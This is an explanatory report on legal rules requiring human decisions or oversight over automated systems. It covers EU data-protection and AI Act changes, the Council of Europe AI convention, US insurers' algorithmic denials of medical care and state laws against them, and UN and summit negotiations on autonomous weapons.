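These changes are not yet law, and the 2018 version of Article 22 applies until the member states and the European Parliament agree on a final text. The member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and Germany wanted the likely effects assessed first, according to Rudl (2026), *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister whose government led the talks, said that the deal would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position, which Rudl expects it to do in February. Its members have tabled over 1,000 amendments, according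 to Rijo (2026), *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

A less noticed part of the package could matter as much. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests for personal data that people made for purposes other than data protection. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, recalls that Uber drivers used the GDPR's right of access to their data to defend their rights as workers. Under the Commission's proposal, a company might have been able to refuse a request from a driver preparing an employment claim. The Council of the EU's May draft narrowed the ground for refusal to requests that the company can show are abusive in intent. Without access to their data, people will often be unable to tell whether a person or a program dismissed them.

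### The delay to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems behind the decisions that Article 22 covers. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes systems that score people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits.

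Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to make the decision. A lender could comply by letting software decide on loans while trained staff monitor the refusals and can intervene. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. Like the GDPR, the act excludes military systems.

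These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 29 June 2026, the member states gave final approval to a postponement, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the rules were postponed because technical standards, official guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce them were all running late.

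That is a fair reason for some delay, because a company can't easily prove that it complies with a standard nobody has written. Rudl nevertheless quotes trade unions, consumer organisations and civil-society groups calling the Commission's wider deregulation agenda the biggest step back for digital fundamental rights. The postponement doesn't change the wording of Article 14, but it has a lasting effect because the act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in 2027 may therefore never have to meet Article 14. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline in 2030.

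### The Council of Europe's convention

The nearest thing to a global treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, but countries outside Europe can also join the convention. The United States, the UK, Israel and the EU signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025. China and Russia have not signed.

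The treaty's parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide "adequate" transparency and oversight, assess risks, give people effective remedies when AI violates their rights, and offer procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects those rights. No article requires a human to make any particular decision. The full obligations apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each government chooses how to address the risks from other private companies, so the treaty might change nothing for the woman's lender.

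The convention also excludes matters of national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. These exclusions made it easier for states with large armed forces to sign, but their signatures are therefore not evidence of their views on who should decide on a military attack.

Signing the convention does not bind a country to its terms. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. At the end of 2025, about fifteen countries and the EU had signed, but the convention had not met that requirement.

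The 2018 update to the Council of Europe's older data-protection convention addresses automated decisions more directly. It would give people a right not to face a significant, solely automated decision "without having their views taken into consideration". This would require someone to hear the person affected, but would not require a human to make the decision. At the end of 2025, the update also lacked the ratifications it needed.

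### When software refuses medical care

Health insurance is the civil field where an automated refusal can most clearly lead to a death. American insurers often decide before or during treatment whether it is medically necessary, and if the insurer refuses coverage, patients who can't pay for the treatment themselves may go without it.

Two disputes in 2023 brought the practice to public attention. In March the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 with the help of a system that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. The doctors formally made every decision, but they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the system used simple sorting rather than AI and covered low-cost procedures that patients had already had.

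In November the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care after less than three weeks of therapy, and his family paid for about a year until he died. The families allege that the company used nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care, in place of doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps plan care and does not decide coverage.

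The families' complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed, and that those who did won more than 90% of the time. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 9,980. We can't assume that 90% of those were wrong too, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if the figures are roughly correct, they show a serious problem with any law that provides a human reviewer only on request, as Article 22 and its British replacement do, since someone recovering from a fracture at 91 would struggle to make that request.

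California took a different approach in SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide what is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An insurer would find it hard to argue that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a refusal had considered any of these. Insurers can still let software approve treatment, which makes sense because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money but does less harm than a mistaken refusal can do to the patient.

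Several states followed in 2025, and their wording differs on the same point as that of the European laws. Under Nebraska's act, an algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for a refusal, which leaves room for a doctor who merely endorses its output. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgment. The Texan, Arizonan and Californian laws are the most demanding in this section on the second of the four tests, because they all require a person to make the refusal in the first place.

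These state laws have limited reach, because federal law largely shields employers from state insurance rules when they pay their workers' medical bills directly, as they do for most Americans insured through work. Medicare, the federal programme for older people, has its own rules, which require a physician or other suitable professional to review a refusal on medical grounds. In January 2026 it began a pilot in six states in which contractors use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. Only licensed clinicians may refuse a request, but the contractors earn a share of the money that refusals save.

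Federal law also narrowed the case against UnitedHealth. In February 2025 a judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare statute overrides them, but let the families proceed with claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about their care.

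## Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The GDPR, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention all leave out defence, so governments have argued about autonomous weapons elsewhere. They have mainly met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any one party can block a text. Since 2023 they have also voted on the subject every year at the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority can pass a resolution, but resolutions aren't binding.

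### From the first meetings to the guiding principles

The CCW's parties took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met three times, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, before the parties set up the formal expert group. The group began work in 2017.

The group's main early result was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in November 2019. Under one of them, "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" because accountability cannot pass to machines. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel accepted this principle, which is among the firmest statements on the subject that the main military powers share.

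This principle, however, requires people to remain responsible, and someone can be responsible for a decision they didn't make. A railway company is responsible for an accident at a crossing with automatic barriers. Likewise, the commander in the earlier example would be responsible for whatever the munition hit. The principle stops the commander from blaming the software afterwards, but it doesn't prevent the launch.

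None of the eleven principles requires a person to choose or approve a target. Human-machine interaction "may take various forms" and can happen at any stage of a weapon's life, so an engineer testing the target-matching years before a war could count. States must operate such weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control", which most armies already have.

### Mandates that left the legal question open

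Campaigners and the Red Cross hoped that the CCW's review conference in December 2021 would start negotiations on a treaty. The American delegate Josh Dorosin had proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported that the conference agreed only to continue discussions. Switzerland (2021), speaking for a group of states, said that the end of the expert group's work that year "disappointed us deeply". The parties told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

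In November 2023 they gave the group a more definite task, quoted in a later United Nations document (2025), to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Elements are paragraphs that could go into an agreement, and "instrument" is diplomats' neutral word for the agreement, which might be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called the mandate "a carefully crafted formula" in the Government of the Netherlands' briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording allowed governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted guidelines to work on the same paragraphs without settling which they were writing.

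The group met formally for thirty days between 2024 and 2026, working from a "rolling text" that In den Bosch introduced in 2024 and revised after each round. Agreement on any paragraph was provisional, so a delegation could accept one for two years and reject it in the last week. The GGE on LAWS put a warning at the top of the December 2025 version that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

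Russia also used the consensus rule on matters of procedure. It would confirm the rules for the parties' annual meeting in November 2024 only if the others restricted observers, so the delegates met informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Russia did much the same two years later.

### The votes in the General Assembly

Austria and its partners took the subject of autonomous weapons to the General Assembly in 2023. Disarmament resolutions go first to the Assembly's First Committee, where every UN member has a vote, and then to the full Assembly, usually in December.

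| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the UN Secretary-General on governments' views |
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | The same |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York, and early completion of the CCW's work |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | The same |
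| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | The same |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | A move to negotiations on "an instrument" in the CCW |

The number of votes in favour has hardly changed, and most of the variation comes from how many delegations were present. But in 2023 governments voted for a report, and three years later about as many voted for the larger step of negotiations. This is the best evidence in the UN record that support is deepening.

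The most important change of side was by the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025 and 2026. Both its government and the request had changed by then, so we can't tell from the votes alone which mattered more. Israel abstained in the first two years and voted against in October 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the other opponents in that vote as Russia, Belarus and North Korea. Russia and Belarus had also opposed every earlier resolution, while North Korea abstained in 2023.

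Some governments changed their votes between the first resolution, in 2023, and the second, in 2024. India went from voting against to abstaining. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine went from voting in favor to abstaining. All six are close to Russia or at war with it, which gives them a reason to be careful about limiting weapons they might need. None of them was among the five opponents in 2026.

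States that voted for the October 2026 resolution did not necessarily support a treaty, because "an instrument" could still be voluntary. Sponsors of these resolutions have softened them before to keep support. Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that some governments' efforts had kept a mandate for treaty negotiations out of that year's text. The 163 votes therefore show broad support for starting negotiations, including from many states outside the CCW, but do not show how many of these states would accept a binding result.

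### What the experts cut in September 2026

The expert group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. It started from a draft report that the chair had circulated in July. In its working paper, the ICRC described each paragraph of the draft.

That draft was already a compromise. It did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer included a provision limiting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Under this draft, the commander in our example could have loaded the profile of a civilian type of truck if the enemy was using such trucks and the attack was otherwise lawful.

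The remaining draft text prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law of armed conflict requires. It called for human judgement and control, with four practical measures for exercising them. It also required testing in realistic and variable conditions, and set requirements for the weapon's predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

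Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that American and Russian opposition made it doubtful on the last day whether the group would agree on anything. The group adopted a report, but only after late changes. Austria's delegate complained the following week of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among those that insisted on changes.

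All four requirements on how a weapon works, from predictability to explainability, were dropped. Under the July draft, the munition's makers would have had to show that it could reliably tell a tank from a lorry on the same chassis, even when both were covered in mud. The traceability requirement would have helped investigators work out why it had struck a particular vehicle. Without that requirement, a government could field a munition that keeps no usable record and still say that the commander is responsible for every strike, but it would be much harder to hold the commander accountable.

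The negotiators also dropped wording on human review of targets that AI had identified. This deletion bears more directly than the others on whether a person makes the decision.

Another change narrowed the text from international law as a whole to the law of armed conflict. A police force or border guard that used an autonomous weapon in peacetime would be subject mainly to human-rights law, which permits lethal force in far fewer circumstances. The ICRC had warned that weapons designed to target people could spread from armies to police.

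The adopted text kept the central sentence, which affirms that human control and judgment are necessary for complying with the law. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate praised the group for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment". This was a real concession, because the American government had for years preferred to speak only of judgment. The chair also pointed to a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, so part of the idea behind predictability remains.

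Delegates disagree about how much practical guidance remains. Italy's delegate saw measures that "concretely translate" judgment and control into practice, while Panama's regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply them. Italy added that people can exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets the limits of a search and then takes no further part could plausibly be exercising them indirectly.

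Another difficulty is that the sentence treats human control as a means of obeying the law. Suppose tests showed that a munition mistook civilian vehicles for tanks less often than trained officers did. Someone who thinks morality requires a human to decide would still want an officer to approve the strike, but someone who sees control only as a means to lawful attacks could argue that the officer's approval had become a source of error. The September text gives no clear reason to reject that argument, and governments that disagree about whether the officer's approval is needed could all accept the text.

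### The case for new rules

Nobody in these talks openly argues that autonomous weapons are exempt from international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Governments disagree about whether those rules are enough for weapons that select their own targets.

States that want a treaty argue that the existing rules assume human decisions. The law places obligations on states and people, and In den Bosch told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some governments see a gap in accountability as a result. If the munition destroys a farmer's lorry, the state may owe compensation. But if the commander followed the manual, the makers met the specification and the officials who approved it saw good test results, a criminal court would struggle to find an individual who intended the strike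 or was reckless about it. New rules could assign duties to each of these people in advance.

Austria's delegate argued for clarity, warning that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. If one army thinks the duty to take precautions allows a half-hour search and another thinks it allows six hours, both will say they comply, and there will be no agreed text to check either claim against.

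The ICRC goes further and thinks some weapons need limits beyond existing law. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not create a significant risk of violations. Existing law already forbids killing a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, but that soldier looks much the same to a sensor as one who is still fighting. A ban on the whole type of weapon would apply before anyone launched it, when it is still possible to prevent the mistake.

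### The case for existing law or guidelines

Russia opposed new restrictions in September, arguing that the law of armed conflict already applied in full and that autonomous weapons had large advantages that could reduce harm. At the November conference, Russia also cited an older working paper in which it had argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against defence interests, according to Jurist.

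Autonomous weapons could reduce harm in some cases. An army that wants to stop a tank column might shell the area with unguided artillery, which is lawful in many circumstances and involves no autonomy. A munition that recognises tanks could stop the column with far fewer civilian deaths. A badly written treaty could ban such munitions while still allowing unguided artillery.

But the main proposals for a treaty don't do this. The ICRC's, for example, would still let armies use the munition against tanks if people kept enough control over it. Disagreement is much stronger over weapons that target people or the kinds of vehicles that civilians also use. The argument from precision is weaker for these weapons, because the machine has to judge what someone is doing as well as what an object looks like.

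The American case is partly about timing. The US delegate said in September that the experts still needed to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The US wanted a mandate of several years, more meetings each year, subgroups of specialists, and voluntary exchanges about what armies do in practice. Wanting to understand a technology before regulating it is reasonable, especially when it changes this fast. Guidelines are also easier to revise than a treaty.

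Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 when, in November 2026, the US asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to an NPR report relayed by Stanciuc. The technology will still be changing in 2031, so the argument for waiting until it settles could justify delay indefinitely, and armies are buying the weapons in the meantime.

Israel has argued in the Geneva talks that existing law is adequate and that autonomy can bring humanitarian as well as military benefits. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel, the UK, South Korea, Japan and Turkey joined the United States in resisting binding rules in November. These governments don't all give the same reasons. Japan and South Korea, for example, stressed in September that any rules should have the major powers' support.

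### China, India and the European middle

In 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons narrowly, as ones that combine several features, including that nobody can stop them after launch and that they can learn and expand their own abilities. The ban would not cover a munition with a fixed target profile and a working abort command. China could therefore support it without giving up any weapon that an army is likely to want.

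China abstained in the General Assembly in 2023 and 2024. In September 2026, its delegate welcomed the experts' report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and hoped for a mandate acceptable to all. The delegate didn't ask for a treaty or rule one out.

India was more open about its concerns. Its delegate called the September elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" but asked for enough time to continue deliberating. India doesn't want rules to stigmatise new technology or hold back peaceful research, and it reminded the meeting that states "inhabit different security realities". It also opposes parallel talks outside the CCW. India was clearly in no hurry to accept a treaty, though none of these views rules out accepting one eventually.

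France and Germany wanted an instrument but did not insist that all of it be binding. Politico reported that France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Switzerland took a slightly firmer line in September, saying it still aimed for a legally binding instrument but could accept a mixture.

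### The Seventh Review Conference, draft by draft

The CCW works through protocols, which are separate treaties attached to the main convention. It has five, on subjects such as blinding lasers, and the most recent dates from 2003. A protocol binds only the parties that accept it.

Before the conference, supporters of a treaty had two proposals for negotiating a sixth protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days in 2027 and another fifteen in 2028.

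Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, 16 November, in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia kept out the observers, including the European Union, and delegates continued informally to get around its veto. Most of what followed took place behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account. Løvold's newsletter, Spoiler Alert, belongs to Lex International, an organisation that supports a treaty, but Politico and NPR report the same main events and result.

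| When | What the draft provided for |
|---|---|
| Early October | Negotiating a protocol, with a draft in 2027 (seven states' proposal) |
| 23 October | Negotiating, with a "draft protocol" by 2028 (Schialer's proposal) |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law |
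| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then a partly binding instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Early in the week a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday opponents had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark text not agreed. The same draft suggested the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

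Friday's "framework protocol" seems to have puzzled almost everyone, because the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols. During the night, the majority made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries such as Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria had feared leaving with nothing. Russia still refused the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

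Negotiators announced that the parties will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under international humanitarian law. According to Jurist's summary of the conference's draft final document, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only after it is drafted whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The change of noun probably matters more than the change of verb, which attracted most of the attention. Governments have "elaborated" treaties before. In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted that convention in 2024. But the cybercrime mandate named a convention as the outcome, whereas the CCW's names only "an instrument".

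Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The mandates did become more concrete. In 2021 the parties agreed to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument", and in 2026 to elaborate the instrument itself. But the parties never agreed that the result would bind them, and Stop Killer Robots had already said that states should reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol. The ICRC also regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

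Russia could have let other states write a protocol and then declined to join it, so it had less to lose from one than its resistance suggests. But a protocol that most states had accepted would still have given other governments and courts a standard for judging Russian weapons, and the consensus rule made it easy for Russia to block one.

Russia was not the only obstacle to a treaty. According to Løvold, the United States also gradually weakened the text, and at least five other governments reportedly resisted binding rules. Because Russia would not change its position, none of them had to show whether it would have used its own veto.

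### Why the counts of supporters differ

Reports on the November conference gave very different numbers of states in favour of new rules. Most of the figures are defensible, but they measure different things.

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives the highest count, 130 states that have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument since its monitoring began. The count includes states outside the CCW, which have no vote there. Because it is cumulative, it can also include states that expressed support years ago and have said little since.

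The figure of 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, is narrower. It counts states that supported moving to negotiations on the basis of the expert group's text, some of which have never explicitly asked for a binding instrument. The total grew quickly, from 46 at the end of 2025, with another 26 joining in March 2026 and four more in the final session. However, the March figure includes support expressed in group statements, such as the African Group's, and a government that joins a group statement may not feel strongly about it. In August, before the last four joined, Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number at "over 70", including 66 parties to the CCW.

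Also, these states supported versions of the text that the group was considering between May 2025 and the start of the final session, before the cuts. Several, including Austria and Panama, later supported negotiations from the weaker version, but we can't assume that all 76 did.

The figure of 98 states dates from the middle of the November conference. The campaign Stop Killer Robots used the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same count as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The headline somewhat overstates the agreement, because a government open to negotiating a treaty may want to see the text before supporting it.

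Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian report that more than 100 states had been pushing for a new law. That figure is compatible with the 130 states that have supported a treaty in general terms, but it can't be compared directly with the 70 CCW parties that backed a particular text. The 163 votes in October are also a different measure, because they were on a non-binding request in New York.

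These totals give no extra weight to the countries that make or use the weapons. Automated Decision Research's record of who spoke in the March session comes a little closer to doing so, because governments with something at stake tend to speak more. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a legally binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Support was therefore half, compared with about two thirds of all UN members on the broadest count. The summary of an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), describes a similar pattern at the November conference, where a majority favoured a binding agreement but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

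## Military declarations and national weapons policy

Any party to the CCW can block a text there, but it can't stop other governments from signing a declaration of their own. Since 2023, groups of governments have signed several declarations on military AI, including one led by the United States and three from a series of summits. None of them is binding, so signing commits a government to little, and a government that doesn't sign probably has a reason. The American and summit texts cover not only autonomous weapons but AI throughout the armed forces, including software that proposes targets for people to approve.

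### The Political Declaration

The United States announced its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023. By 1 November that year, 32 states had endorsed it, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin Gump, 2024) reports that the number had reached 54 by March 2024, when the endorsing states first met. They included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The South China Morning Post noted that China had not joined, and Russia has not either.

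The final text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for accountable use of AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". It lists ten measures, including training, senior oversight and safeguards. People who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems. States should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

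None of the ten measures requires a person to choose a target or approve an attack. The commander in the earlier example could endorse them all and still launch a munition that searches a hundred square kilometres for half an hour. The safeguard against failure doesn't need a person either. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks, an army lawyer, give the example of space rockets with AI-enabled self-destruct systems, which react faster than people can.

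Much of the declaration is existing American policy in a form other countries can adopt. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's own AI principles, and they cite the Pentagon's senior reviews of autonomous weapons as an example of the oversight the declaration recommends. The United States therefore had little to change, while a smaller army with no rules on testing or training may have had more to do. The endorsers promised to carry out the measures and to release "appropriate information" about how they did so.

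That work may have stopped. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), Horowitz and Kahn suggested that another forum could take over some of the training and support "previously done" under the declaration.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Each summit has ended with a voluntary text.

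| Text | States endorsing | States attending | US | China | Russia | Words on the human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | About 80 | Yes | Yes | No | "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Not a summit text | Yes | No | No | "responsible human chain of command and control" |
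| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | 96 | Yes | No | No | "human judgement and control over the use of force" |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 by July | 85 | No | No | No | "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" |

The number of states that endorsed the text at The Hague is approximate because reports differ. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57, while Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* said more than 60. Courthouse News reported that 60 signed and another 20 attended without signing, which matches the 80 government representatives in the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023*. About three quarters of the governments present therefore joined. The organisers had not invited Russia, so its absence from the list is weak evidence of what it thought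 of the text.

In Seoul the number of endorsers was about the same, but more governments attended. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 61 supporters. Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military* reported that 96 nations had sent representatives, so a little under two thirds supported the text. China took part in the ministerial talks but chose not to support it, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024).

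When the 2026 summit closed, 35 of the 85 states present (41%) had endorsed its text, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 three weeks later, and the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45 by July. Even if all 45 attended the summit, they would be only 53% of the states present. The list includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine, but not India or Israel.

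### What the three summit texts require

Endorsers of the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) undertook to "work to ensure" that people remain responsible and accountable for decisions. They also stressed human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". A government could cite these limitations either to justify slowing a system down or to excuse a person who had no time to check it. The endorsers also recognised that adopting AI too late may lead to a military disadvantage.

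The Seoul text went furthest on control. As reproduced in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), it declares that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that states should maintain appropriate human involvement, including "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of ...". Measures can relate to control without securing it, so a training course for weapon operators would probably qualify.

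*REAIM Pathways to Action*, the A Coruña text from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is more practical. It recommends that states keep audit trails, report incidents, set clear procedures for investigations and consider appointing a senior official for responsible AI. It also states that AI that helps people make decisions should not replace their judgement, and that the appropriate level of human involvement depends on the operational context, what the system does, its risks and benefits, and how tired its operators are.

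The A Coruña text left out the Seoul text's wording on control over the use of force and its clause on nuclear weapons. It adds no rule about who must decide on an attack, so the governments that did not join were not rejecting a stricter rule. The United States had accepted firmer wording on control than this in Seoul.

Official summaries can make these texts sound stronger than they are. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the Seoul text outlines principles to ensure "meaningful human control", but the text doesn't contain that phrase. Anyone who relied on the ministry's summary would think that 61 governments, including that of the United States, supported the campaigners' standard.

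### Why support fell

Several delegates told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that governments unsure of their relationship with the United States have a reason to avoid statements of principle it might oppose. They add that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul.

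The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, gave a more general reason. He described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. If she is right, some of the earlier support depended on the texts being vague.

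RSIS, a Singaporean research school, also blames the summit's loss of momentum after it was delayed from 2025. It rejects the suggestion that a rival process at the United Nations drew governments away, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI.

The second of those resolutions is evidence that governments had not simply lost interest. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that the General Assembly adopted it in December 2025, two months before the summit, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The resolution arranged just three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, but the United States still voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

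Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland co-sponsored that resolution but were not on Spain's list in July. All four rely heavily on American protection against Russia, which fits what the delegates told Reuters. But Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, endorsed the A Coruña text, so fear of offending Washington can't be the whole explanation.

Governments seem to have stayed out because of their alliances, their rivals and the burden of more detailed commitments. None of these reasons is an objection to human responsibility, but they are discouraging on the fourth test. If a government won't sign a voluntary text because it might annoy an ally, there is little reason to expect it to give up a useful weapon for the same principle.

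### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, is a better guide to what American forces must do.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review, so officials must first determine whether a new weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous. A weapon that can be set to choose its own targets counts as autonomous, even if the army intends to leave that setting off.

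Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the review too. The main exemption is for weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles under an operator's supervision, provided they fire only at objects such as incoming missiles. Another covers non-lethal, non-physical attacks on objects, such as jamming a radar.

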